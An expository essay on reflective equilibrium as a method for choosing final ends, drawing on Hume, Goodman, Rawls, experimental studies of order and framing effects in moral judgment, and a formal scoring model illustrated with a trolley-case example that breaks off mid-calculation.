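# Reflective equilibrium and the choice of final ends: narrow and wide reflection

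## What reflective equilibrium is and why final ends call for it

Reflective equilibrium is a method for working out what to think, chiefly about ethics, by adjusting judgments and principles to each other until they agree. A person starts with judgments they already hold, for instance that a certain act was cruel or that a certain kind of life is good, and looks for general principles that would account for them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, the person changes one or the other and tries again. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for rules of inference in *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), and John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Brun, Betz and Beisbart also trace its use in logic and theories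 of rationality in *Reflective equilibrium* (2025).

The method may also help people decide what to value for its own sake, a question that ordinary practical reasoning leaves open. Something a person values in this way, and not only as a means, is a final end (some writers say "terminal value").

### Where means-end reasoning stops

In means-end, or instrumental, reasoning, we take an end as given and look for the best way to reach it. Suppose someone has two job offers. One pays 60,000 a year and leaves her 20 free hours a week; the other pays 45,000 and leaves her 35. If her end is income, she should take the first job, and if it is free time, the second. If she cares about both, she needs a rate of exchange between them. The second job pays 15,000 less a year for 15 more free hours a week, so she should take it if she values each weekly hour at more than 1,000 a year. But she can't learn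 from this calculation whether she values the time that highly. She can ask what she wants the money for, and if the answer is a house, she can reason about means again with the house as the end, but someone could then ask why she wants the house.

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 *Enquiry* on morals, Hume follows such a chain of reasons to its end. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. He might instead answer the second question by saying that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume argues that we cannot want each thing for the sake of another forever, so something must be desirable on its own account.

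The regress argument shows that anyone who wants things for reasons of this kind also wants something for its own sake. Hume went further and concluded that ultimate ends "can never, in any case, be accounted for by reason" and depend entirely on sentiment, while reason shows us how to attain happiness or avoid misery. This follows from the regress only if we also assume that the only way to give a reason for wanting a thing is to name something else it brings about. Hume had other grounds for his conclusion, chiefly that reason judges only facts and relations, and that nobody can find the blame in an act of ingratitude among either. But the assumption about reasons matters most here, because a method for choosing final ends has to offer reasons of some other kind.

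Aristotle made a similar remark some two thousand years earlier in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that we deliberate "not about ends but about means". A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade; each assumes the end and considers how to attain it. Scholars dispute how much he meant to rule out, and his examples are weaker than they look, because a doctor who has now settled on healing may well have wondered at eighteen whether to become a doctor. Perhaps she had a further end in view, such as a good life, but that raises the question of what a good life contains.

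### Goodman's circle and Rawls's two versions

In Goodman's account of inference, the search for justification stops in a similar way. A particular deduction is justified by conforming to the rules of logic, and the rules are valid if they accord with the particular deductions people actually make and accept. Some philosophers had justified the rules by a self-evident axiom and others by the nature of the human mind, but Goodman thought the answer "lies much nearer the surface". He granted that his answer looks circular but called the circle virtuous. People drop or amend a rule when it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. On his account, the resulting agreement is the only justification that either the rules or the inferences need.

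Goodman compared the process to defining a word. A good definition of "tree" includes what people already call trees, excludes what they refuse to call trees, and helps them decide cases that usage leaves unsettled. Sometimes a definition overrides usage, as when people accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales. Final ends resemble rules of logic in that neither follows from anything more basic, yet Goodman's proposal still offers a way to criticise a rule. The resemblance is limited because people already agree about a great many deductions, but agree far less about what is worth wanting for its own sake.

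A few years before Goodman's lecture appeared, Rawls asked in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between people's competing interests. He proposed to start from the considered judgments of competent judges, which are roughly those they make calmly, with the facts in hand and without a personal stake. He then looked for an "explication" of these judgments, meaning a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same verdicts as the judges, case by case.

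An explication by itself only describes how certain people judge, so Rawls added four tests of whether its principles are also reasonable. It counts in their favour if they match the considered judgments of competent judges, can win the judges' free acceptance after open discussion, and can settle questions on which opinion is divided, such as the justification of punishment. The fourth test is that a principle should sometimes prevail over a judgment that conflicts with it. In Rawls's example, people often condemn others for faults of character, but many will withdraw the blame and keep the rule when reminded that nobody deserves condemnation for traits that would have been the same whatever the person chose.

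This last test already contains the two-way adjustment, although the paper as a whole relies on a special class of judges being reliable. *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* describes the later change in Rawls's method as a move away from foundationalism, on which some beliefs support the rest, and towards coherence, on which beliefs support one another. By 1971 Rawls had dropped the competent judges. "For the purposes of this book," he wrote, only the views of the reader and the author count.

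In that book Rawls works "from both ends", sometimes altering the premises from which the principles follow and sometimes withdrawing judgments, until the principles and judgments match. He calls the result an equilibrium because the two coincide, and reflective because we then know which principles our judgments conform to and what premises those principles come from. Some judgments serve as "provisional fixed points" that any acceptable theory has to fit, such as the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Rawls allows that we may have to withdraw even these. People are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, and there they may look to the principles for guidance.

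A restaurant bill illustrates the adjustment. Four friends eat out and the bill comes to 120. One of them, Ana, holds the principle that friends split a bill equally, so each owes 30. She also judges that it was unfair to take 30 from Tom, who had only a soup that cost 9. She cannot keep both the principle and the judgment as they are. She can amend the principle, so that friends split equally unless their orders differ a good deal. Or she can give up the judgment, on the grounds that Tom came for the company and could have ordered what he liked, and that the differences will roughly even out over a year of dinners. Neither Goodman nor Rawls supplies a formula for choosing, but Rawls observes that people more readily give up a judgment when they find an explanation that undermines their confidence in it. Ana might find one if she recalled that she had been cross all evening with whoever picked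 the restaurant. Whichever she revises, she then has to test the result against other cases, such as a friend who always orders the most expensive dish.

### The method, the state and the original position

Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" to mean more than one thing. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy course, lists a possible state of someone's beliefs, a method for doing philosophy, and a theory of what makes beliefs justified. The state is agreement between judgments and principles. The method is going back and forth between the two in an attempt to make them agree, which may never succeed. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach the state in its most demanding form. He also warned that an equilibrium may not last, since one new case or argument can upset it.

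A person can use the method without accepting the theory of justification. Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes two readings of Goodman. On the epistemological reading, rules and judgments in equilibrium are justified by definition, because justification consists in that sort of coherence. On the methodological reading, mutual adjustment is the proper way to conduct the inquiry, but whether the results are justified remains open. The second reading commits a person to much less, so it is the safer starting point for thinking about final ends.

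Rawls's original position is also different from reflective equilibrium, though both appear on the same pages of his book and readers easily confuse them. The original position is an imagined meeting at which equals choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", where none of them knows how rich, talented or well placed he or she is. Rawls remarks that a man who knew he was wealthy might propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, while a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. Without that knowledge, neither can tailor the principles to his own case. The original position is therefore a device for deriving principles from conditions that people already find fair, and Rawls uses reflective equilibrium to check it. If the principles chosen at the meeting clash with considered judgments, he can redescribe the meeting or revise the judgments. The Stanford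 Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone else could use reflective equilibrium without imagining any such meeting.

Confusing the two would be especially harmful when the subject is a person's own ends. The veil hides the parties' conceptions of the good from them, so that these cannot influence the choice of principles, and within the original position "systems of ends are not ranked in value". That suits a theory of fair terms between people who want different things, but it doesn't help someone who wonders what to want, because the veil hides the ends she is trying to think about.

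The method has two forms. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles that already roughly fit her judgments, and she makes only minor changes to those judgments, so she ends with a tidier version of what she thought before. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, which are views on matters such as psychology or the nature of persons that bear on which principles to accept. The philosopher Norman Daniels worked out the role of these theories. Wide reflection may leave her judgments largely intact or change them radically.

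### From justice to a person's own ends

Rawls developed the method for questions of justice, so using it to settle a person's final ends needs a separate argument. In the 1951 paper, he distinguishes judgments about the moral worth of persons, the justice of actions, and the value of objects and activities, and he offers principles only for actions. The judgment that knowledge is worth having for its own sake concerns the value of an activity, so those principles don't cover it. In the later book, Rawls studies the "sense of justice", a capacity he compares to a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. Speakers apply rules that they could not state, and the linguist tries to state them. It is not obvious that people have a comparable capacity for telling what is worth pursuing. If they don't, principles fitted to a person's ends might describe little more than what she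 has happened to like.

A person pursues an end, but reflective equilibrium works on judgments, which she can affirm, doubt or withdraw. A principle can agree or conflict with her attachment to friendship only once that attachment takes the form of a judgment, perhaps that friendship is worth having even when it brings nothing else.

Several remarks in *A Theory of Justice* nonetheless support extending the method to final ends. In a footnote that refers to Goodman, Rawls says that the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments "is not peculiar to moral philosophy", and he holds that much the same criteria identify considered judgments of any kind. He also mentions considered judgments about which things are good, or "judgments of value", as a separate class that a theory such as utilitarianism must account for before it defines the right as maximising the good. The method could start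 from these judgments, though people may not hold enough of them, or hold them firmly enough, to test a principle against. It is also unclear whether Rawls would have taken this approach, since he treats a person's ends mainly through an account of rational plans of life.

The best reason to attempt the extension is that it lets a person question a final end without asking what the end is for. The man in Hume's example hates pain and cannot say why. Suppose he also finds that he would refuse a pill that removed all his grief for a dead brother. Then either his end is only to be free of some narrower class of pains, or his refusal is a reflex that he would disown on reflection. He can think about which of these is true, and may change his mind about what he values, without ever treating freedom from pain as a means to something further. His reasoning is a counterexample to the premise that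 a reason for wanting a thing must always be something else that it brings about.

Hume could accept most of this. He proposed to consider the circumstances in which people approve of actions and to "extract some general observations" about their sentiments, which comes close to fitting principles to judgments. He would add that when the man finally chooses between the principle and the pill, a feeling decides. The method does not refute this, because a person who uses it settles each conflict by what seems more credible to her after reflection, and that seeming may itself be a sentiment. With the method, though, she need not exempt any end from criticism merely because it is final.

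To apply reflective equilibrium to her own ends, a person first decides which of her judgments to start from. She then looks for principles that account for those judgments, and revises one or the other where they conflict. Next she considers rival views, arguments and background theories. She applies the resulting views to her ends, keeping some, dropping others and deciding which should give way when they compete. Finally, she asks whether she could have reached a different result from the same starting judgments, whether other people would reach the same result, and whether the fit among her views is any reason to trust them.

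## Choosing the judgments to start from

Suppose Ruth, a lawyer who is thinking of cutting her hours, lists what she believes is worth having for its own sake and rates her confidence in each entry from 0 to 10. Close friendship is worth having even when it brings no pleasure (9). Standing in her profession is worth having (8), and so is time alone in wild places, whether or not she enjoys it (4). Her last entry is that only pleasant experience is worth having for its own sake (7). This contradicts the other three. She also wrote the entry about standing in the week when her firm's partners were voting on her promotion. Philosophers disagree about whether she should remove any entries before she tries to bring them into agreement.

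### Which judgments to admit

David Lewis would have let Ruth keep all four judgments. He held that our intuitions and our philosophical theories are both "simply opinions", and that a philosopher can reasonably aim to bring them into equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Goodman for a similar view. The judgments are only starting points, so Ruth can drop a bad one later. Lewis also gave a reason not to discard judgments too early. If a theory contradicts what we can't help thinking "outside the philosophy room", we have not reached a real equilibrium. If Ruth strikes out professional standing but still thinks every working day that it matters, her shorter list leaves out one of her actual judgments.

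Most writers follow Rawls and accept only considered judgments, so they ask about a person's ability (is she informed?), opportunity (is she calm?) and motive (does she have a stake in the result?). Ruth then drops the entry about standing and keeps three.

Rawls wrote these conditions for questions of justice, and the one about motive does not fit final ends well. Everyone stands to gain or lose by the answer to what they should live for, so on a strict reading Ruth would have no considered judgments on the subject. A more sensible reading excludes only judgments made by someone with a stake in reaching a particular answer. Ruth had such a stake in the week of the vote, when she had a reason to want standing to be worth the years she had given it, whether or not it was. Norman Daniels noticed that the condition about calm may beg moral questions, because excluding judgments people make when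 they are upset presupposes that strong feeling distorts judgment. A woman who decides at a friend's funeral that she has given too much to her work may be exaggerating, or she may have noticed something she ignores the rest of the year.

Rawls would also discard judgments made with hesitation or little confidence. If Ruth sets the minimum confidence at 6, she drops her judgment about wild places and keeps the other two entries. T. M. Scanlon defends a modest version of this rule as a compromise with practical limits, since nobody can account for everything she is half inclined to think. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be given up during reflection, but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. Carl Knight adds that the rule can make a distorted outlook worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person with far-right commitments who also sees some appeal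 in equality and liberty, but hesitantly. Under the rule he discards the hesitant judgments, though a principle he had not yet considered might have supported them. Ruth's view of wild places could be similar, if she is unsure of it mainly because nobody she works with talks that way. Raz seems to be right, since the rule saves time but most hinders the people whose confident judgments are worst.

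Gerald Gaus favours a stricter test that would exclude clearly unjustified beliefs, which he calls "epistemic liabilities", from the start. He quotes with approval W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian's advice to drop a belief after looking in vain for evidence for it. If Ruth applied that advice to final ends, she might have nothing left. She can't produce evidence that friendship is worth having the way she could for the claim that it lowers blood pressure. Kenneth Walden replies to such proposals that what counts as justification should itself be settled during reflection, with all the relevant theories in view. A rule that settles it beforehand prejudges the outcome, and would do so drastically for final ends.

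A milder rule would exclude only judgments that rest on factual mistakes or are logically inconsistent. Nobody should object to correcting the mistakes. But if "inconsistent" means inconsistent with each other, Ruth would have to choose between friendship and the view that only pleasant experience matters before she had started to think about either. She wanted to use the method to make that choice.

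Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out a difficulty for every filter, which is that the filter needs a justification too. Whether people judge worse when they are upset, or hesitant, or about to be promoted is partly an empirical question. They propose to treat the answers as background theories, which a person brings in during reflection and uses to decide which of her views to reject. Ruth could therefore keep all four entries, each with a note of how sure she was and what was going on when she wrote it. (Whether any of them deserves credence at the outset is a question about what the method justifies.)

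Beisbart and Brun also argue that the inputs should be the views a person actually accepts, whether or not they are intuitions. She may have a strong intuition that she believes is false, just as one line can still look longer than another after she has measured both and found them equal. That intuition should be left out. But a conclusion she worked out last year and still accepts should be included, even though it isn't an intuition.

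### Particular and general judgments

Three of Ruth's entries concern one kind of thing, and the last is about everything. Judgments can vary in scope this way. Rawls wrote in 1974 that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", from verdicts on single situations up to first principles. A judgment is something Ruth already holds, while a principle is a candidate for representing what she holds. "Only pleasant experience is worth having for its own sake" is a judgment in her notebook, but it is a principle when a friend proposes it to her as the best account of the other entries.

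Some philosophers would trust judgments at only one level of generality. Rawls's 1951 procedure started only from verdicts on particular cases. This is attractive because people often take their general views from a book or a parent without noticing what those views imply. Peter Singer takes roughly the opposite position. He distrusts many reactions to particular cases but, as Beisbart and Brun note, accepts some basic moral principles as "rational intuitions". His position also has an advantage, because a general judgment is less likely to depend on the details of one vivid example.

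Relying on only general or only particular judgments looks unsafe for choosing final ends. If Ruth trusted only her general judgment about pleasant experience, she would rule out friendship before comparing the two. If she trusted only her judgments about particular things, she could never learn that several of them rest on a general view she would reject if she saw it written down. She would do better to keep both kinds and examine how she came to hold each judgment.

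### Wanting something and judging it worth having

A desire is not yet an input to reflective equilibrium, though a person listing her final ends may start with what she wants. Suppose Ruth wants people to remember her after her death. She may also endorse this desire, meaning that she is content to have it and wouldn't take a pill to remove it. And she may judge that being remembered is worth having for its own sake. People can have any one of these attitudes without the others. An athlete may endorse her craving to win because it gets her out of bed to train, while thinking that winning is worth nothing in itself. Someone who is depressed may judge that friendship is worth having and feel no desire for it.

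If Ruth judges that being remembered after her death is worth having for its own sake, her judgment contradicts the principle that only experiences are worth having for their own sake, because she will not experience being remembered. She has to revise one of them. But if she only wants to be remembered, she can consistently accept the principle and keep the desire, just as a man can want a cigarette while believing that smoking it would do him no good. Endorsing the desire is a further attitude towards it, and it contradicts the principle only if it includes the judgment that being remembered is worth having for its own sake.

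Desires conflict in a different way. Someone who wants to spend August in Norway and also wants to spend it at home can't do both, but neither desire is mistaken. A longer August would solve her problem, whereas no amount of extra time or money would reconcile Ruth's judgment with the principle.

Philosophers who agree with Hume that value judgments are sentiments have to explain why these judgments seem to contradict each other as ordinary statements do, and several have tried. Ruth doesn't need that explanation to make her list. Her desires can still help by prompting judgments. If she notices that she wants to be remembered, she can ask whether she thinks being remembered is worthwhile and add her answer to the list, whether it is yes or no.

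### Order and wording

Being informed, calm and disinterested, as Rawls requires, may not be enough to make people's moral judgments reliable. Experimenters have found that many people's verdicts on moral cases change with features that seem irrelevant, such as which case they read first. Some philosophers replied that these were the verdicts of amateurs, and that trained philosophers would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence and describes how experimenters then tested it.

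Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one case, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. People who read Push first tended to condemn both pushing the man and flipping the switch, while people who read Switch first tended to accept flipping the switch but still condemned pushing. The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other groups.

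The experimenters then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who had read Push first. When the experimenters also arranged a second pair of cases to push opinion the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

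One reader of Schwitzgebel's post objected that these philosophers had done nothing wrong, since finding a principle to fit one's judgments about cases is a respectable way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found after the fact may well be true, but that the judgments behind it had varied with something the philosophers themselves would not count as a reason. Both have a point, and that is awkward for reflective equilibrium. The philosophers may have adjusted principle to judgment exactly as the method recommends, and an accidental feature of the questionnaire would still have influenced which principle they accepted.

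Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, slightly above what psychologists usually call medium. Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2 (0.18 standard deviations). A third case, Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a man through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path, changed from 4.8 to 4.3 (0.31). *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) had argued that order affects judgments only of acts people normally find acceptable, and only straight after a case they condemn. The large change for Switch fits that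 pattern, but the smaller changes for Push and Drop suggest that order effects are not limited to such cases.

The experimenters also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Half the participants read the same options described by how many would die. Some read about a nuclear accident with the same structure. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 32% when it was about people saved. The odds of choosing the gamble were therefore about 8 times as high with the deaths wording (79 to 21, compared with 32 to 68). Among the non-philosophers, the shares were 83% and 43%, and the odds were 6.4 times as high.

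The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases (a median of 98 seconds on the first, against 49), but the order and wording effects were no smaller. Fifteen seconds is not much time for reflection. But the effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said their opinions had been stable before the experiment, and this is harder to dismiss because they had presumably thought about the cases for years. These subgroups were small, though, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

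The 2015 results give less reason to doubt general judgments. Philosophers endorsed double effect at nearly the same rate in both orders (59% and 62%), so the striking 2012 result did not recur. But the design had changed, and only 66 philosophers were in the condition closest to the original. Answers about another principle did shift. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than doing it less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

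Some of the effects may also not be errors. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and read "will die" the same way, which would make it sensible to answer the two versions differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, since experts should know that the numbers are meant exactly, but they allow that some other reading might make the responses rational. They did not test judgments about final ends, and Ruth's view of friendship may well be more stable than anyone's judgments about the boxcar cases.

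### Does thinking for longer help?

Earlier research had suggested that reflection changes moral judgments in a definite direction. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had people complete the Cognitive Reflection Test before they read moral dilemmas. The test consists of three short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. People who took the test first more often gave the utilitarian answer, favouring the act with the best total result. In a second experiment, people read about consensual incest between adult siblings, along with a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strength of the argument mattered more when they had time to think.

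Neither finding has held up well. In *Estimating the reproducibility of experimental philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2021) successfully replicated about 70% of 40 studies, but FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists their attempt on the 2012 paper among the failures. It also lists a second failure, in which people who had seen the sums first did not give more utilitarian answers. Two larger Czech studies, with 347 and 717 students, repeated the incest experiment and gave participants either no time or two minutes to reflect. According to *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment: Two Preregistered Replications* (2022), the stronger argument had a very small effect in the larger study and none in the other, and time to think did not change its effect in either.

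In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making people more careful. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds, some expected double pay for the right answer, some knew they would have to explain themselves, and some solved a mathematical puzzle first. The cases came from the theory of knowledge and language, not from ethics. In one, a woman reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped days ago, and participants were asked whether she knows the time. Most philosophers say she does not. Among 179 people, none of the four treatments made a detectable difference. In a follow-up with 264, those who expected extra pay were more likely to say that she does know. The paper reports five studies with more than 1,800 participants altogether, and its general conclusion is that people judge the same way with or without encouragement to reflect.

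Kneer and colleagues say that they tested reflection in a thin sense, meaning attention and effort. When Antti Kauppinen defended reflective judgments, he meant judgments reached through a dialogue in which a philosopher varies the examples, draws out implications and offers other interpretations. Kneer and colleagues doubt that philosophers' own judgments usually come from anything so thorough. This is a good reply to someone defending philosophy as it is practised. It matters less to someone who recommends reflective equilibrium, because she can concede that people seldom reflect this thoroughly and still advise them to do so. The experiments count against the hope that judgments will improve if people merely slow down, but they don't test what happens when a person finds that two of her judgments conflict and spends a month on the problem.

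Newer work has found a different effect of reflection from the one Paxton and colleagues reported. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. If that result holds up, it will be hard to maintain that careful thinkers naturally tend towards utilitarian answers.

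### Singer's argument for discounting some judgments

Singer thinks it is better to sort judgments by what causes them than by how carefully people made them. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) he drew on experiments in which Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Dilemmas like Push, in which one person harms another directly, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than dilemmas like Switch did. Singer explained the difference by evolution. Our ancestors lived in small groups where all violence happened at close range, so people evolved to recoil from that kind of violence. They evolved no such response to throwing a railway switch, because nobody could kill that way. Singer concluded that the difference between our reactions reflects this history and has no moral significance, so we should discount the reaction against pushing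 and rely on judgments with a more rational basis, such as that five deaths are worse than one.

The brain scans can't establish this conclusion by themselves. They show at most that emotion is involved, and an emotional response may be a response to something that matters. Singer also needs the premise that killing at close range is morally no worse than killing at a distance, which is itself a moral judgment. It also isn't obvious that the "rational intuitions" he keeps have a more reliable origin, since natural selection presumably shaped them too.

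The 2015 ratings supply part of the missing premise from people's own opinions. Push scored 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7. Push and Drop differ mainly in whether the killer touches the victim, so physical contact seems to account for about 0.8 of the 1.6 points between Push and Switch. Yet around 60% of respondents said that harming someone in a personal way is morally the same as harming them less personally. If they meant it, many of them had reason, by their own standards, to discount that part of their reaction. The figures are for groups, however, so they don't show how many individuals were inconsistent. The other 0.8 points, between Drop and Switch, would be expected from people who accept double effect, as about 60% of the philosophers did. Singer would need an argument against that doctrine to discount this half of the difference.

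Singer thought his argument counted against reflective equilibrium itself, because he saw the method as treating our intuitions as data. Folke Tersman replied in 2008 that this depends on how far the argument goes. If it shows only that certain judgments are unreliable, a person using the method can accept this as a background theory and drop those judgments. If it shows that no moral intuition is reliable, it threatens every attempt to support a moral claim by argument, including Singer's. Singer had anticipated the first of these replies, and complained that once wide reflection lets us reject any intuition, the method is no longer distinctive. Beisbart and Brun answer that the method still rules out starting points that are beyond revision, which many rival theories of justification allow. They add that we shouldn't expect a general theory of justification to identify which intuitions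 are credible.

Tersman's reply seems sound, and it applies to ends as well. Someone may tell Ruth that she values professional standing only because her ancestors competed for rank. This gives her a reason to doubt the judgment if she agrees that such a cause has nothing to do with whether standing is worth having. But her attraction to pleasant experience also has an evolutionary history, so if she uses the argument against one judgment, she should also consider it against the other.

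### Signs that a judgment is unreliable

Low confidence in a judgment is a reason to doubt it, but high confidence does little to show that it is reliable. There is stronger reason for doubt if the judgment changes when only the order or wording has changed, if the person had something to gain by believing it, if it depends on a factual mistake, or if it is best explained by a cause that she herself considers irrelevant.

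Ruth can check for some of these. Suppose shorter hours would cost her 15,000 a year and free 15 hours a week. She asks whether she would make that trade. Then she imagines that she already works the shorter week, and asks whether she would give up the 15 hours for another 15,000. If she refuses both, she is favouring whatever she imagines already having, and she shouldn't yet rely on her judgment about which is worth more. The effect of order is harder for her to test, because the experimenters compared different people and she can't forget what she read first. She could go through her list again some weeks later, starting from the other end, or show it to several friends in different orders and see whether their answers differ.

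Another remedy is to tell people about the bias. When a reader suggested this for the philosophers, Schwitzgebel said he didn't know what would happen. It might reduce the effect, or it might increase it by strengthening people's wish to be consistent, and even a stable answer could be wrong. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side-effect effect?* (2026) reports a similar attempt to correct a different pattern, in which people's willingness to say that someone knew about a side effect depends on whether it was harmful or helpful. In three experiments, the researchers showed participants both cases at once, gave them the Cognitive Reflection Test, and explained the effects to them. They present the results as a challenge to the view that the pattern is a mistake. If a pattern survives every attempt to correct it, it may reflect what people actually mean.

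Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that feedback, social support and changes to how people encounter a choice might help more than further thought. Feedback on final ends is hard to get, since nobody can mark Ruth's answers right or wrong, but other people can tell her when she seems to be defending something she has already made sacrifices for. She can also wait. If she still rates professional standing at 8 six months after the vote, her stake in the promotion probably wasn't the whole explanation, and she can remove the note beside that entry. If her rating has dropped to 3, she should keep the entry on the list at 3.

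## Narrow reflection and how it fits principles to judgments

Ruth now has a list of judgments and needs principles that account for them. Goodman and Rawls gave no rule for deciding which to revise when the two conflict. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) supplies one through a formal model, simple enough for a computer to run, that scores every combination of judgments and principles. Some critics had suspected that the method was only a collection of metaphors, but the model shows at least that it can be stated consistently.

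### Commitments and theories

The model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences and their negations. The implications between sentences are also fixed. A person's commitments are the sentences in the pool that she accepts. They can be particular or general, and she need not take a view on everything. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may still conflict indirectly, for instance if she accepts two sentences and denies something that follows from them.

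A theory is a set of principles, which can be any sentences from the same pool. Unlike the commitments, a theory must be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves. At any moment the person has a set of commitments and a theory, and the two may conflict.

### How the model scores them

The score combines three measures, each with a maximum of 1. The first, account, is the fit between the theory and the commitments. For each sentence in the pool, there is a penalty of 1 if the theory contradicts a commitment, 1 if a commitment does not follow from the theory, and 0.3 if the theory implies something on which the person has no view. If D is the total of these penalties and N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations, then

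account = 1 − (D / N)²

This rewards a theory that implies everything the person accepts and nothing else. The smaller penalty gives her a reason to accept what her theory implies.

The second measure, systematicity, rewards a theory that gets many consequences from few principles:

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content)²

Two principles that together imply seven sentences score 0.98, while two principles that imply only themselves score 0.75. A single principle always scores 1, even if nothing else follows from it, and an empty theory scores 0.

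Faithfulness, the third measure, compares the person's current commitments with the ones she started from. There is a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment she has dropped, and also 1 for each she has reversed. New commitments cost nothing. If E is the total,

faithfulness = 1 − (E / N)²

Because of the squaring, later misfits lower account more than the first. In a pool of four sentences, the first full penalty lowers account by 0.0625 and the second by a further 0.1875.

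The overall score, Z, is a weighted sum of the three, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = (weight × account) + (weight × systematicity) + (weight × faithfulness)

Baumberger and Brun describe reflective equilibrium as a balance between a "conservative" pull from the views a person starts with and a "progressive" pull from her aims as an inquirer. In the model, faithfulness supplies the conservative pull and systematicity the progressive one. Only the third criterion, called account, connects her theory to her commitments.

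### The steps, and why they come to an end

The person begins with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory, then alternates between two steps. In the first, she holds her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest Z. In the second, she holds the theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest Z. If several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one of them at random. She stops when she reaches a fixed point, where neither step changes anything. Faithfulness always compares her current commitments with her original ones, so moving away from them in small steps lowers it as much as moving the whole distance at once.

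This process always ends. At each step her current view is one of the options, so Z never falls. She keeps that view in a tie and changes it only for one that scores strictly higher. Returning to a state she has left would therefore require Z to fall, so she can't do it. A finite pool allows only finitely many states, so she eventually runs out of improvements. She may still not reach the best state overall, because she could stop at a point where changing her theory alone or her commitments alone wouldn't help, but changing both at once would.

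### A worked example

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Its four sentences come from a reconstruction of Judith Thomson's article on trolley cases:

- s1: A judge may not save five hostages from rioters by framing an innocent person and having her executed.
- s2: A bystander at a switch may divert a trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
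- s3: A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five workmen.
- s4: A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The general sentence, s4, implies s1 and s3, and it implies that s2 is false. Suppose a woman accepts s1, s2 and s3 and has no view on s4. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. With an empty theory, none of her three commitments follows from anything, so account is 1 − (3/4)² = 0.4375 and

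Z = 0.55 × 0.4375 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.3406

She now looks for a theory. If she adopts s4 as her only principle, it contradicts her judgment about the switch (a penalty of 1), and she has not yet accepted s4 itself (0.3). Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.8944. A single principle has a systematicity of 1, and she hasn't changed any commitments, so

Z = 0.55 × 0.8944 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.9419

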